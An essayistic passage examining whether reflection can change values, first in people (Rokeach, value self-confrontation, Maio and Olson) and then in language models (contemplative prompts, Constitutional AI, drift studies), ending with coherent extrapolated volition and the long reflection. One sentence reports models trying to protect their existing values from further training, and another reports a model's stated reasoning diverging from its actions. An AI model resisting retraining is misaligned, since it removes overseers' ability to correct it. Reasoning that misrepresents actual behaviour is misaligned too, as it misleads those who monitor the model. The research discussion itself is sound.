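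Old experiments on inconsistency generally deserve some caution. In a 1983 study, students who voluntarily wrote an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus came to support the ban more than students who felt forced to write the essay. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories and got results that put the theory in doubt. Rokeach's students didn't write essays against their own opinions, so the new results don't refute him, but they make it riskier to trust a neat explanation just because the original experiment came out as predicted.

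In *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube and colleagues (1994) reviewed the research on Rokeach's method. They found support for the claim that it produces lasting change, but thought researchers still had to work out why.

### Confronting dieters

The method also works for aims that have nothing to do with other people. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* first found that people who succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, unlike those who failed. The researchers then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to an adapted version of Rokeach's session, a group discussion, or no treatment. Over two months, the people who had the session lost more weight than the others, and they kept it off for another year. Changes in their rankings suggested that they succeeded because they had come to value wisdom more relative to happiness.

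Weight is a better measure than a questionnaire because participants can't change it by giving respectable answers. But people who join a weight-loss study presumably want to lose weight already, and the session seems to have helped them rearrange their priorities to do so. The swindler might benefit in the same way. If someone showed him that successful fraudsters value patience more than excitement, he might become dissatisfied with his own ranking and grow more patient.

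### Values that nobody has had to defend

A person can also ask what justifies their values, rather than comparing them with each other. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) suspected that people would find this surprisingly difficult. They thought of values as truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. For example, people may never have needed a reason to value honesty if they have never heard anyone argue against it.

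In one experiment, asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values changed how important they rated those values. In a second experiment, this happened only if the researchers hadn't supplied supporting arguments. In a third, people's ratings predicted their related attitudes less well after the analysis than before it, but only among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the company they are in.

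Thinking about a value can make a person's report of it less informative. A woman who tries to explain why loyalty matters and can think of only weak reasons may give it a lower rating, yet still be unable to sleep after letting a friend down. Her rating would then reflect the quality of her arguments more than the strength of her concern. Maio and Olson's experiments show that reflection can unsettle stated values, but not that it improves them.

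Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, asked whether preparing arguments would make a value harder to undermine. In their first experiment, some participants either argued for equality directly or answered objections to it. Everyone then read a message attacking equality. Those who had prepared arguments were less persuaded by it than those who hadn't.

Here, reflection prevented a change in values. That could protect a decent person who falls in with persuasive bad company. But Bernard and colleagues measured resistance to a message, not whether anyone treated people more equally afterward. The participants were also defending a value that most people accept. A selfish man who rehearsed the case for putting himself first might become harder to persuade too.

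Having reasons for a value may also help people act on it. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, tried to separate the effect of thinking about reasons for a value from the effect of just having the value in mind, because a reminder alone may change what people do. They describe reasons as having a "motivating effect". If this is right, a person who thinks she should help others but rarely does might benefit from working out why she should. It is less clear what the exercise would do for someone who doesn't think she should help.

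### Thirty minutes on helping others

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to strengthen benevolence values, the motivation to help and care for others. Their 30-minute session combined self-persuasion, people's wish to stay consistent, and cues that bring an idea to mind without much thought. A comparison group did exercises about how flexible personality is. The researchers measured how important benevolence was to participants before and after the session.

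The session raised benevolence values among American students in the first experiment and Israeli students in the second. The Israeli students also became more willing to volunteer to help others. In the third experiment, the increase in benevolence values lasted at least four weeks.

Arieli and colleagues conclude that people can change their values without information about what others value, but McLellan's students didn't change theirs without it. The difference may be that the benevolence exercises openly emphasised helping, while McLellan's students had to recognise a fault in a list of words. In both cases, an experimenter had decided how the students' values should change.

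The evidence is also limited. The three experiments had 142 participants in total, and each experiment split its participants into two groups. The students could probably guess that the researchers hoped they would value helping more, and may have answered to please them. That is less likely after four weeks, though some students may have remembered what they had written. The four-week result also concerns how important students considered benevolence, not whether they were willing to volunteer or actually did. A useful further test would be a matching exercise in praise of ambition. If it raised ambition just as easily, that would suggest the technique doesn't favor benevolence over other values.

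Comparison groups are essential in this kind of work because values can shift without any exercise. Bardi and Goodwin's *Dual Route to Value Change* cites a study by Hofmann-Towfigh in which German adolescents came to value power and achievement more, and benevolence and concern for people in general less, over one school year. In a school like that, an exercise that kept benevolence steady would have prevented a decline.

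Baumsteiger (2019), in *What the World Needs Now*, tested a programme for young people that included watching an uplifting video, doing helpful things, and reflecting on how those acts related to their values. In an experiment with 116 people, the programme increased helpful behaviour, and the increase was still there a month later. Because the programme combined these activities, the experiment can't show what the reflection contributed. People who spend weeks doing favours may keep doing them out of habit, as Hume's remarks about custom would suggest.

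### Better reasoners and wider concern

All these exercises were short, and a lifelong habit of careful moral reasoning might do more. McLellan has some evidence on this from interviews with the same 300 students, using a method designed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg that classifies people by how they reason about moral dilemmas. Compared with students at lower levels, those at the highest level had more stable value rankings, and their rankings resembled one another's more. Their ranking of equality also predicted their racial attitudes better than it did for the other students.

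So the more advanced reasoners had values that fitted together better. But McLellan couldn't assign people to reason well, so differences in upbringing or education might explain both the reasoning and the values. Stable values also aren't necessarily good ones, and because he measured racial attitudes with a questionnaire, we don't know whether the advanced reasoners treated people better. Participants' level of reasoning also made little detectable difference to how they responded to his sessions.

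What a person reflects on may matter more than how well he reasons. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* contrasts two ways of coming to care about more people. Under the Golden Rule, a person treats others as he would want them to treat him, so he begins with what he wants for himself. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi recommended that people start with their concern for those close to them and extend it to others. For example, a mother who can't bear to see her son go hungry might ask herself why the hungry boy next door should matter less.

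The swindler couldn't begin Mengzi's exercise. He could start applying the Golden Rule, but might stop at the step where he rejected Nagel's argument.

The participants in these experiments were mostly university students, and even those who were content to rank equality last probably had friends they would have hated to hurt. The results therefore show what self-examination does in people who already have ordinary social motives. To find out what it does in people without them, researchers would have to try Rokeach's session on people such as psychopathic offenders who can say what is right without caring much about it, and then see how they behave when they have nothing to gain from being kind.

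## Experiments with language models that reflect

With language models, researchers can run comparisons that would be impossible with people. They can copy a model exactly, train one copy to be selfish, and then give both copies the same prompt asking them to reflect. But a language model learns mainly by predicting text that people have written, which makes its reflections hard to interpret.

A language model asked to write the swindler's thoughts during a sleepless night of self-examination will probably make him sorry by morning. Scrooge reforms overnight in *A Christmas Carol*, as do many characters in other novels, sermons and memoirs, but hardly anyone publishes an account of searching his conscience and finding nothing there. A model that has learned how such passages usually end can reach a conclusion that favors kindness without any of the human drives that Byrnes thinks kindness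 depends on.

The standard of concern for others requires no particular feeling, so a model could still meet it. But it is hard to tell whether reflection contributed.

### What lasts after the conversation

A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. They stay the same when the model reflects during a conversation. The reflection influences later answers only because it becomes part of the text the model is responding to, so a new conversation starts with the model as it was before. Some systems save notes between conversations, but the model goes back to its old behavior if it isn't given the notes.

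Training a model on what it wrote while reflecting, or on the answers it gave afterwards, adjusts its parameters so that it produces similar text in future. The effect remains when the reflection is no longer in the model's context. This could give the model a lasting new value, but somebody usually decides which reflections to train on, and that person's values influence the result.

### Buddhist principles in a prompt

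*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis et al., 2025) argues that developers should build AI systems around four Buddhist ideas instead of relying on external rules. Mindfulness, as the paper uses the word, also covers awareness of the consequences of one's actions. Emptiness is the recognition that goals, beliefs and values are provisional and depend on context. Non-duality means giving up the sharp boundary between self and others. Boundless care is impartial care for the flourishing of all beings.

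They expect mindfulness to help a system notice harmful subgoals as they form, emptiness to keep it from clinging to any single goal, and non-duality to leave it with no opponent to compete against. They add boundless care to turn this openness into active kindness, which suggests they don't expect the other three to be enough. They propose building these ideas into a system's design or training, but their two experiments used only prompts and didn't change the models' parameters.

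The first experiment used 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection of potentially harmful prompts on subjects such as violent crime and hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each request unmodified and then under each of six instructions. Four of the instructions expressed one principle each, and a fifth combined all four. The sixth, "prior relaxation", was a version of emptiness that had the model write down its reflections on its own assumptions before answering. GPT-4o also graded the answers out of 100.

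| Instruction | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. The gain for the combined instruction was 0.96 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call large.

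But the score measures more than safety. Harmfulness makes up only 20 per cent of it, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together make up 40 per cent. In one example, a student asked for help cheating in a test. Without an instruction, the model said it couldn't assist. Under the boundless care instruction, it sympathised with the student's stress and suggested talking to the teacher. Neither answer helps the student cheat, but the second is warmer, which the grading scheme rewards.

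The combined instruction also ends by telling the model to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm and compassionate. These qualities closely match three of the grading criteria, which carry 45 per cent of the weight, so the model may score better partly because the instruction names what is being graded.

### Whose values were they?

Comparing these instructions with no instruction can't separate the effect of contemplation from the effect of being told to behave well. Comparing meditators with people on a waiting list has a similar problem. A fairer test would include an instruction of similar length that only told the model to be kind and careful.

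The instructions can be roughly compared with one another because some are much more about other people than others. Under boundless care, the model had to put the relief of suffering first, and under non-duality, it had to treat everyone's well-being as interdependent. Even the mindfulness instruction mentioned compassion and required the model to look out for harmful impulses. The emptiness instruction, which was to hold goals lightly and admit uncertainty, didn't mention other people and had the smallest effect. Boundless care scored 7 points higher, a difference that chance would not easily produce with 100 answers for each instruction.

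Prior relaxation was the only instruction with a separate stage of reflection. It prompted the model to examine possible harms and ethical considerations as well as its assumptions, but did no better than the instruction to put suffering first. So the moral content of an instruction seems to have mattered more than how much the model reflected. Similarly, altruism rose in the ReSource Project after compassion training but not after attention training.

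The prompts therefore seem to have supplied much of what they appeared to draw out. If a researcher tells a model to treat every being's suffering as a sign that it has gone wrong, and the model then gives a more caring answer, the researcher chose the aim. Training had already taught the model what caring answers look like and made it ready to follow instructions. The swindler may have heard very similar words every week at his meditation class. He understands them, but nobody has trained him to do as the teacher says.

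### Cooperating with someone who never cooperates

The second experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Laukkonen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play ten-round games against three opponents that differed in how likely they were to cooperate. They compared the contemplative instructions with an unmodified prompt and averaged the results over 50 games.

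The contemplative instructions increased cooperation, and most also increased the two players' combined score. The emptiness and mindfulness instructions had milder effects. *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo's blog post about an attempt to repeat the experiment, reports that the effect size was more than 7 standard deviations.

An effect that size would be astonishing in a study of people, but here the standard deviation measures how much one model varies from game to game. Suppose a model cooperates in 10 per cent of rounds without an instruction and 80 per cent with one, and the standard deviation between games is 10 percentage points. The effect size would already be 7. Fifty games with one model also mainly test how consistently that model follows the instruction, so they are not comparable to one game each with fifty people.

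When the opponent always cooperated, GPT-4.1 nano cooperated fully under every prompt. The swindler would have exploited such an opponent once he was sure it wouldn't retaliate. Uncertainty about retaliation may explain the model's cooperation, but the model still started out behaving much better than he would, so the experiment can't show how contemplation affects a ruthless player.

Shimo's version included a harder test, in which three models each played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies. One strategy defected every time, so a selfish player would have no reason to cooperate with it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, normally cooperated with it in 5 per cent of rounds. With an instruction based on the four principles, the model cooperated in 95 per cent and lost by 96 points to 1.

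This resembles returning the neighbour's savings when nobody will ever know. However, Shimo had the models answer with a single word each round and switched off written reasoning in the one model that offered it. Qwen 2.5 went from almost never cooperating with this opponent to almost always cooperating, without writing any reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that an instruction can produce this kind of result without reflection.

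The other two models changed less. Against the opponent that always defected, Qwen 3.5 9B's cooperation rose from 10 to 20 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 10 to 25 per cent. Shimo took this as a sign that more capable models resist such instructions. But Shimo ran each condition only once, and a result in Shimo's code repository, *contemplative agent rules*, counts against this interpretation. Across all six opponents, Shimo's wording raised Qwen 3.5 9B's cooperation by 5.8 percentage points, while wording that followed Laukkonen and colleagues more closely raised it by 29.2. The model was equally capable both times, so the wording probably explains the difference.

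### Training on self-criticism

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a way to make this kind of change last. In *Constitutional AI*, they started with a model that they had trained to be helpful and that would often help with harmful requests too. The first stage had four steps:

1. The model answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
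2. The researchers show it a principle from a written list, the "constitution", and ask it to criticise its answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites its answer to deal with the criticism. The researchers can repeat this with other principles.
4. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and judged which fitted a principle better. The researchers turned these judgements into a reward for further training. The final model was less harmful and more inclined to explain its objections than to dodge the question.

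Here the model's parameters did change, so it behaved differently even when the constitution wasn't in its prompt. But people wrote the constitution. If they had written a con artist's rules instead, such as never alarming the victim, the same steps would presumably have made the model better at conning people.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the criticism was necessary, by asking models to rewrite their answers without criticising them first. Small models improved less this way, but skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. This is one of the few results that separate the effect of self-criticism from the effect of the standard the models were given, and for the large models the standard seems to have been enough. Current models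 reason far better than those of 2022, so criticism might help them more.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer and gives reasons for the values it describes instead of just listing principles. Claude helps turn it into training material, for instance by writing example conversations and ranking possible answers. Anthropic hopes that Claude will think about these values and recognise them as its own. If it does, that will be only weak evidence that the values are good, since a model trained on the con artist's rules might approve of those too. Models have also sometimes tried to protect their existing values from further training, as one would expect from the argument about the pills.

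### The same questions for good and bad models

To find out what reflection itself does, researchers need to give the same task to models with different values. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. The researchers gave versions of a model extra training in which none, 75 per cent or all of the examples were harmful. They then tested each version for self-interest, varying how much reasoning it wrote before answering. They measured the reasoning in tokens, which are short pieces of text (256 tokens is a few sentences).

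The table shows what percentage of answers on the self-interest test counted as aligned (roughly, well behaved). The last two rows come from subtracting the reported gaps from the first row.

| Harmful examples in the extra training | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| 75 per cent | 63.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| All | 44.6 | 73.5 | 79.8 |

Reflection appears to help. The worst version gave aligned answers less than half the time when it answered immediately, but about four-fifths of the time after reasoning at length. Most of the improvement came in the first few sentences of reasoning. On a second measure, concerning oversight, reasoning also removed most of the gap between the versions.

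The paper, however, describes the reasoning as hiding the effect of the harmful training. Reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the worse answers should return when someone asks the model to reply without reasoning first.

Reasoning may have uncovered something that was already there, as the dentist did for the mother with toothache. The model learned from human writing before its harmful training, and reasoning may give that earlier learning more influence over the answer. Or the model may use the reasoning to work out which answer people would approve of. Neither explanation requires the model to have gained a new value. Some of the gap may also have closed because the best version, already near 100 per cent, had little room to improve. After 4,096 tokens, the version with only harmful examples was still 17 points behind.

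Reasoning doesn't always lead models to express more concern for others, either. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's well-known map of human values, in which concern for others lies opposite power and achievement, and openness to change lies opposite security and tradition. Step-by-step reasoning shifted the values expressed by every tested model towards order, tradition and achievement, and left concern for others largely unaffected. If reasoning by itself brought out compassion, we would expect concern for others to increase.

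The study also found that models trained to follow instructions moved towards a human reference point, while base models, which have only learned to predict text, moved less consistently. But the difference is small in the two examples it gives. GPT-3.5-Turbo was 9 degrees off the human direction and Qwen3-8B-Base was 17 degrees off, whereas a random direction would be about 90 degrees off on average.

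A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it then does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but rarely acted on them in its final reply. When it mentioned security or universalism, which is concern for people in general, it acted on them more often. The paper suggests that later training may have taught the model to filter out self-interested values. If so, a researcher who read only GPT-4o's reflections would think it more selfish than its replies show. If a model had instead learned to talk about compassion but pursue profit, the researcher would think it less selfish than it is.

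### Models that talk for a long time

A minute of reasoning, or a few thousand tokens, may be too little to change a model's values, and it is far shorter than ten years of practice. Long conversations, especially those a model has with itself, are a closer match. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B, an older model from Meta, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

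*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for such drift inside three other models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with the models' usual helpful assistant persona. It weakened most often in long conversations about philosophy and therapy, and usually stayed stable in conversations about coding. Reflective subjects therefore seem to unsettle a model's personality, but the experiment didn't measure values. A model might start to sound like a mystic or a poet without changing how it treats people.

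Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other freely, they tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual unity. Some meditators describe a similar progression. But expressing universal love requires no sacrifice, and human writing about consciousness often follows the same progression. To learn whether the models had become kinder, someone would have had to interrupt them and offer a choice in which helping meant giving something up.

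*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracked values over time by having models play characters in a series of conversations. Each character had a value profile based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. When GPT-4o played the characters, only 1.9 per cent of them changed under a strict criterion and 0.8 per cent under a lenient one.

Those numbers probably understate the change. The researchers compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late shift would appear smaller than it was. Many characters with moderate profiles also ended up more traditional and more concerned with survival than their profiles specified, and the study's title implies that much of this happened before the researchers began measuring drift. The models were also playing assigned roles, so a character's stability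 shows that a model can stay in character but tells us little about whether the model's own values would change.

### A comparison that would isolate reflection

None of these experiments isolates reflection, because each result has another possible explanation, such as a moral instruction, a developer's choice of standard, or values left over from earlier training. A better experiment would start with three copies of one model. Researchers would train the first to help others even when that leaves it worse off, the second to pursue its own gain, and the third to pursue a goal that human writing hardly ever praises or condemns, such as making paperclips.

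Half the copies of each kind would then get the same neutral instruction to think at length about what they want and whether they want to keep wanting it. The instruction shouldn't mention suffering, honesty or compassion. The other half would write equally long essays on something like the history of bridges. Every copy would then face choices in which helping someone meant giving something up and nobody seemed to be watching. Finally, the researchers would train each copy on everything it had written, not just the passages they liked, and repeat the choices in new conversations.

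If the selfish copies became more efficiently selfish and the paperclip copies made better plans for making paperclips, the sceptics would have good evidence, at least about these models. If all three kinds became kinder after reflecting and the essay writers didn't, the sceptics would need to explain why. They could still say that long reflection had drawn the models back towards the human writing they first learned from, which includes many stories of selfish people who become generous.

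Researchers could test that reply by repeating the experiment with new models trained on text without moral reflection. They couldn't remove every trace of concern for others, which appears even in recipes and football reports. But they could remove sermons, confessions and stories like *A Christmas Carol*, then see whether reflection still led the selfish copies to change their values.

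## What follows for deliberate value change and long reflection

Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that people, or machines acting for them, should follow idealised values, which are the values someone would hold after reflecting under better conditions, such as with more knowledge and time. Any such process has to start from somebody's existing values. If reflection can't create concern for others from nothing, the people who start the process need to have some already, or its designers have to add it.

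### Making judgements fit together

The philosopher John Rawls described a process that many moral philosophers now use, and called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements she makes calmly and confidently, when she has nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements agree. For example, she may like the principle that the right act is whatever produces the most happiness, but also be sure that slavery is wrong. When she sees that the principle could justify enslaving a few people to please many, she will probably change it.

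The agent supplies the judgements and her confidence in them. The process of reflection adds consistency and, in its more demanding version, knowledge of rival theories.

The swindler stands to gain from his neighbour's savings, so he would have to set aside most of his opinions about them. He could still judge disputes between strangers and might work out a respectable theory of justice. But Rawls had in mind people who want to act on their sense of justice, and the swindler would end up like the offenders who can say which acts are wrong but don't care.

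### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a much more ambitious process, which a very powerful AI would carry out for everybody. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him. The AI would similarly work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

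In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that Fred, in the sense that matters, doesn't want Steve dead.

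That conclusion depends on Fred's wish to stop hating. The swindler wishes he worked harder, and extrapolating his wish would make him work harder at swindling.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that most people are too rotten for their extrapolated wishes to be any better. He replies that the critic must be comparing people with something nicer, and that this nicer picture came from a human mind. The extrapolation can start from whatever in the critic is repelled by rottenness. This is a good answer to a critic who is repelled, but it doesn't work for a swindler who can picture an honest man well enough to imitate one and isn't bothered by the comparison.

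Yudkowsky's decision to include everyone therefore matters a great deal. He rejects extrapolating each person separately and giving them what they would individually want, partly because of infants. He argues that a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the aim of becoming an ordinary adult, so extrapolating from it alone might produce something very strange. The expectation that babies will grow up comes from their genes and their parents. Likewise, any concern for the neighbour in the final result would come from people other than the swindler, who would outvote him even if he hadn't changed at all.

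In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky uses Rawls's term to describe the plan, which is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". An AI would look for whatever had the most coherent support among all the views people might hold at the end of their reflection.

### Taking a very long time

A long reflection would leave more of the thinking to people. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that once humanity is reasonably safe from destroying itself, it should spend a long time working out what it wants before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. The participants would bring their own values and habits of argument, and the plan would give them time, safety and an agreement to wait.

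Waiting could be worthwhile even if nobody's values changed, because people would have time to discover that a plan wouldn't work. But extra time doesn't by itself favour kindness. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes also worries that the outcome would depend on the rules for debating and governing, with no obvious way to tell which rules are correct. For instance, if any group could veto a proposal, the result might be very different from what a majority would choose. The participants could reflect on the rules too, but they would need rules for that reflection.

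### People who start with different drives

Byrnes thinks nearly all humans have the same kinds of innate drives, but in different strengths. For example, people differ in how strongly they feel compassion, desire revenge, and want to be liked. These differences matter because many moral questions involve conflicts between drives.

Two sisters might disagree about how harshly to punish an unrepentant killer. They could read everything about his childhood, the prisons and what deters murder until they agreed on every fact, and still want different things. One might feel mainly that his suffering would be one more bad thing, while the other feels mainly that he deserves it.

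Byrnes guesses that people in general, not just unusual cases such as sociopaths, would end up with importantly different values after reflection. Nobody has watched people reflect for long enough to check. Growing up together might bring the sisters' values closer, as Yudkowsky hopes, but Grube's students reacted differently to the same facts about their values, depending on how they saw themselves.

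Yudkowsky's plan doesn't require everyone to agree. He suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. (He was already rethinking these rules before he finished the paper.) The rules would protect people from being governed by a stranger's peculiar conclusions. But if Byrnes is right about how much people differ, there might be little that enough people would agree to let the AI do.

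More knowledge can also create differences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to find good hunting and become chief, with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large random grid could end up with every cell off. It is hard to believe that the hunter-gatherer secretly wants to know this too. Years of education could make him want to, but a different education might have made him want to compose operas. Telling Fred where the diamond is seems very different, because Fred already wanted the diamond.

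### The order of thoughts

Even one person, with one set of drives, might end up in different places depending on what he thinks about first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a man who holds three beliefs:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
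3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three together aren't. Suppose the man makes his beliefs consistent by keeping whichever two he considers first and rejecting the other. If he starts with 1 and 3, he will conclude that he should give away the money. If he starts with 1 and 2, he will decide that distance matters after all. If he starts with 2 and 3, he will conclude that he may let the child drown.

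A careful person wouldn't reason so mechanically. Carlsmith's man would give up the third belief if he had to choose, and if he stays less sure of that one, the order shouldn't matter. But his confidence may change while he reflects. Byrnes points out that once someone starts to like a certain way of thinking, the rules for all his later thinking change. The man will distrust his feeling that he may buy the suit if he first comes to admire people who follow an argument wherever it leads, but he will distrust the argument if he first comes to admire people who trust their instincts. He can go back and check for mistakes, but he will use the standard he has since adopted.

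Byrnes contrasts moral thinking with mathematics, where the axioms determine what can be proved, whatever order someone proves it in. In moral thinking, the starting points can change along the way, and he thinks a person might even keep returning to views they had left behind.

Full information doesn't seem to solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it she will say that it opened her eyes. Someone with full information would presumably know what it is like to have read the novel. To say what she really values, we have to decide whether her idealised self should read it, and the facts don't seem to settle that.

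We can't simply rely on which kind of reflection she favours now, because she may be undecided or mistaken about that too. Asking which kind she would favour after ideal reflection is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Her approval afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either, just as the swindler's wouldn't.

Carlsmith thinks idealised values still have some use, since many different idealisation processes might agree on a good deal. He doubts, for instance, that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, which gives him good reason not to do so. He recommends treating such selves as advisers whom we can overrule. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject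 that self.

This is sensible advice for the friend, who already dislikes cruelty. But the swindler could follow it too. If he learned that ideal reflection would turn him into a saint, he could see that the saint lives modestly and has no money, and decide not to become him.

### People who may resist reflection

David Althaus, who has written about the long-term dangers of malevolent people, argues that some human values might be incompatible with a good future even after idealisation. He worries most about fanatical ideologies and malevolent traits such as sadism, psychopathy and spite.

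One of his reasons is that the people concerned may not let reflection change them. A fanatical creed typically forbids criticism and treats doubters as evil. Some malevolent people reflect on their own cruelty and approve of it, and they see empathy as weakness. Another is that they may want others to suffer as an end in itself. A sadist enjoys other people's suffering, and a fanatic may believe that wrongdoers deserve it. In Althaus's pilot survey, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Tentative agreement with a strange hypothetical is weak evidence of what anyone would do, but it suggests that the wish to punish isn't confined to a few tyrants.

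One reply is that fanatics tend to have false beliefs and would give them up if they knew more. Althaus accepts that this may happen, but he thinks some fanatics would see giving up their faith as the greatest possible evil and would rather use advanced AI to make the world fit their beliefs. Yudkowsky more hopefully imagines terrorists who are building an AI, ask what advice they would give to an enemy doing the same, and realise they should take it themselves. He would want them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. But his terrorists are unusually afraid of being wrong, unlike the people Althaus is worried about.

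Althaus concedes that some people with malevolent traits don't endorse their urges when they reflect on them, and would change if they could, though he doesn't know how many. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a woman who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. She has a reason to look for help, and reflection might show her where to find it.

Her wish doesn't automatically deserve priority, though. Carlsmith asks why a desire about our desires should count for more than the desires themselves, and a torturer might equally wish to lose his last traces of pity. We have hope for the woman because she already objects to cruelty.

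The swindler isn't malevolent in Althaus's sense, because he gets nothing out of his neighbour's suffering. Althaus worries less about ordinary selfishness, partly because better technology could let people be kind while giving up less. Selfish people might also accept a slightly less efficient method that caused much less suffering if altruists paid them the difference. Such a deal could protect the neighbour without making the swindler any kinder.

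### Changing oneself indirectly

People can't usually change what they want just by deciding to, but they can decide to do things that will change it. A debt collector notices that other people's distress no longer bothers him, and he doesn't like this. He finds a different job, moves closer to his sister and gets treatment for his drinking. Reflection led him to make these changes, and living with them for two years made him gentler.

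Choosing one's company is probably the most familiar way to change one's own values. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes people who think of bees as little machines but come to care about them after reading a blog post or after their friends start caring. He also describes a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires are connoisseurs. So someone who chooses her friends is partly choosing her later values. Their influence can make her worse as easily as better.

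Byrnes traces much of this to Approval Reward. The swindler lacks it, so spending time with good people might teach him which opinions to express without making him hold them.

He would also need a motive to seek out whatever might change him. A court might give him a good reason to attend therapy by offering a shorter sentence. But if he expects the therapy to make him generous, he has the same reason to stop it from working that Agent 1 had to refuse the pill, so he might attend every week while trying not to change.

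A man who is indifferent to others is more likely to change if he doesn't expect to. He might join a choir to meet rich widows and find, after three years, that he cares when one of them is ill. If he had reflected more carefully on how the choir would change him, he might have stayed at home and remained indifferent.

A selfish man has a more promising motive to change his values if he cares about his own enjoyment and isn't particular about its source. If a treatment would let him enjoy other people's happiness as much as he enjoys a good dinner, he might reasonably expect a more pleasant life and agree to it for that reason. Giving money to widows wouldn't then seem a waste to him, as long as he enjoyed it. But no known treatment does this reliably, and even if one did, he might care only about the pleasant feeling and not about whether the widows were better off.

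He might also be motivated by curiosity about affection, as Callard's student is by curiosity about music. But he would have to be curious enough to risk his present way of life, and most curiosity isn't that strong.

Indirect change is much easier for a person who already cares a little. For example, a woman who thinks she is too selfish can spend more time with generous friends or train in compassion, and she has no reason to want this to fail.

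### The value drift dilemma

Anyone who designs a powerful AI or plans for the distant future faces the same choice between protecting values and letting them change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls it the "value drift dilemma". Unless designers fix certain values in an AI, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after enormous changes in technology and understanding. But fixing those values rules out moral growth, and the AI's values may break down in a world that nobody imagined.

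Yudkowsky gives an example that counts against locking in current values. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have begun to doubt abolition if they had known it would lead there. He expects that even a very good future would include something that horrifies us. He has considered letting one broad-minded person look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. That person might forbid something that later generations would be right to accept, though the approval of later generations is no safer a guide than our present horror.

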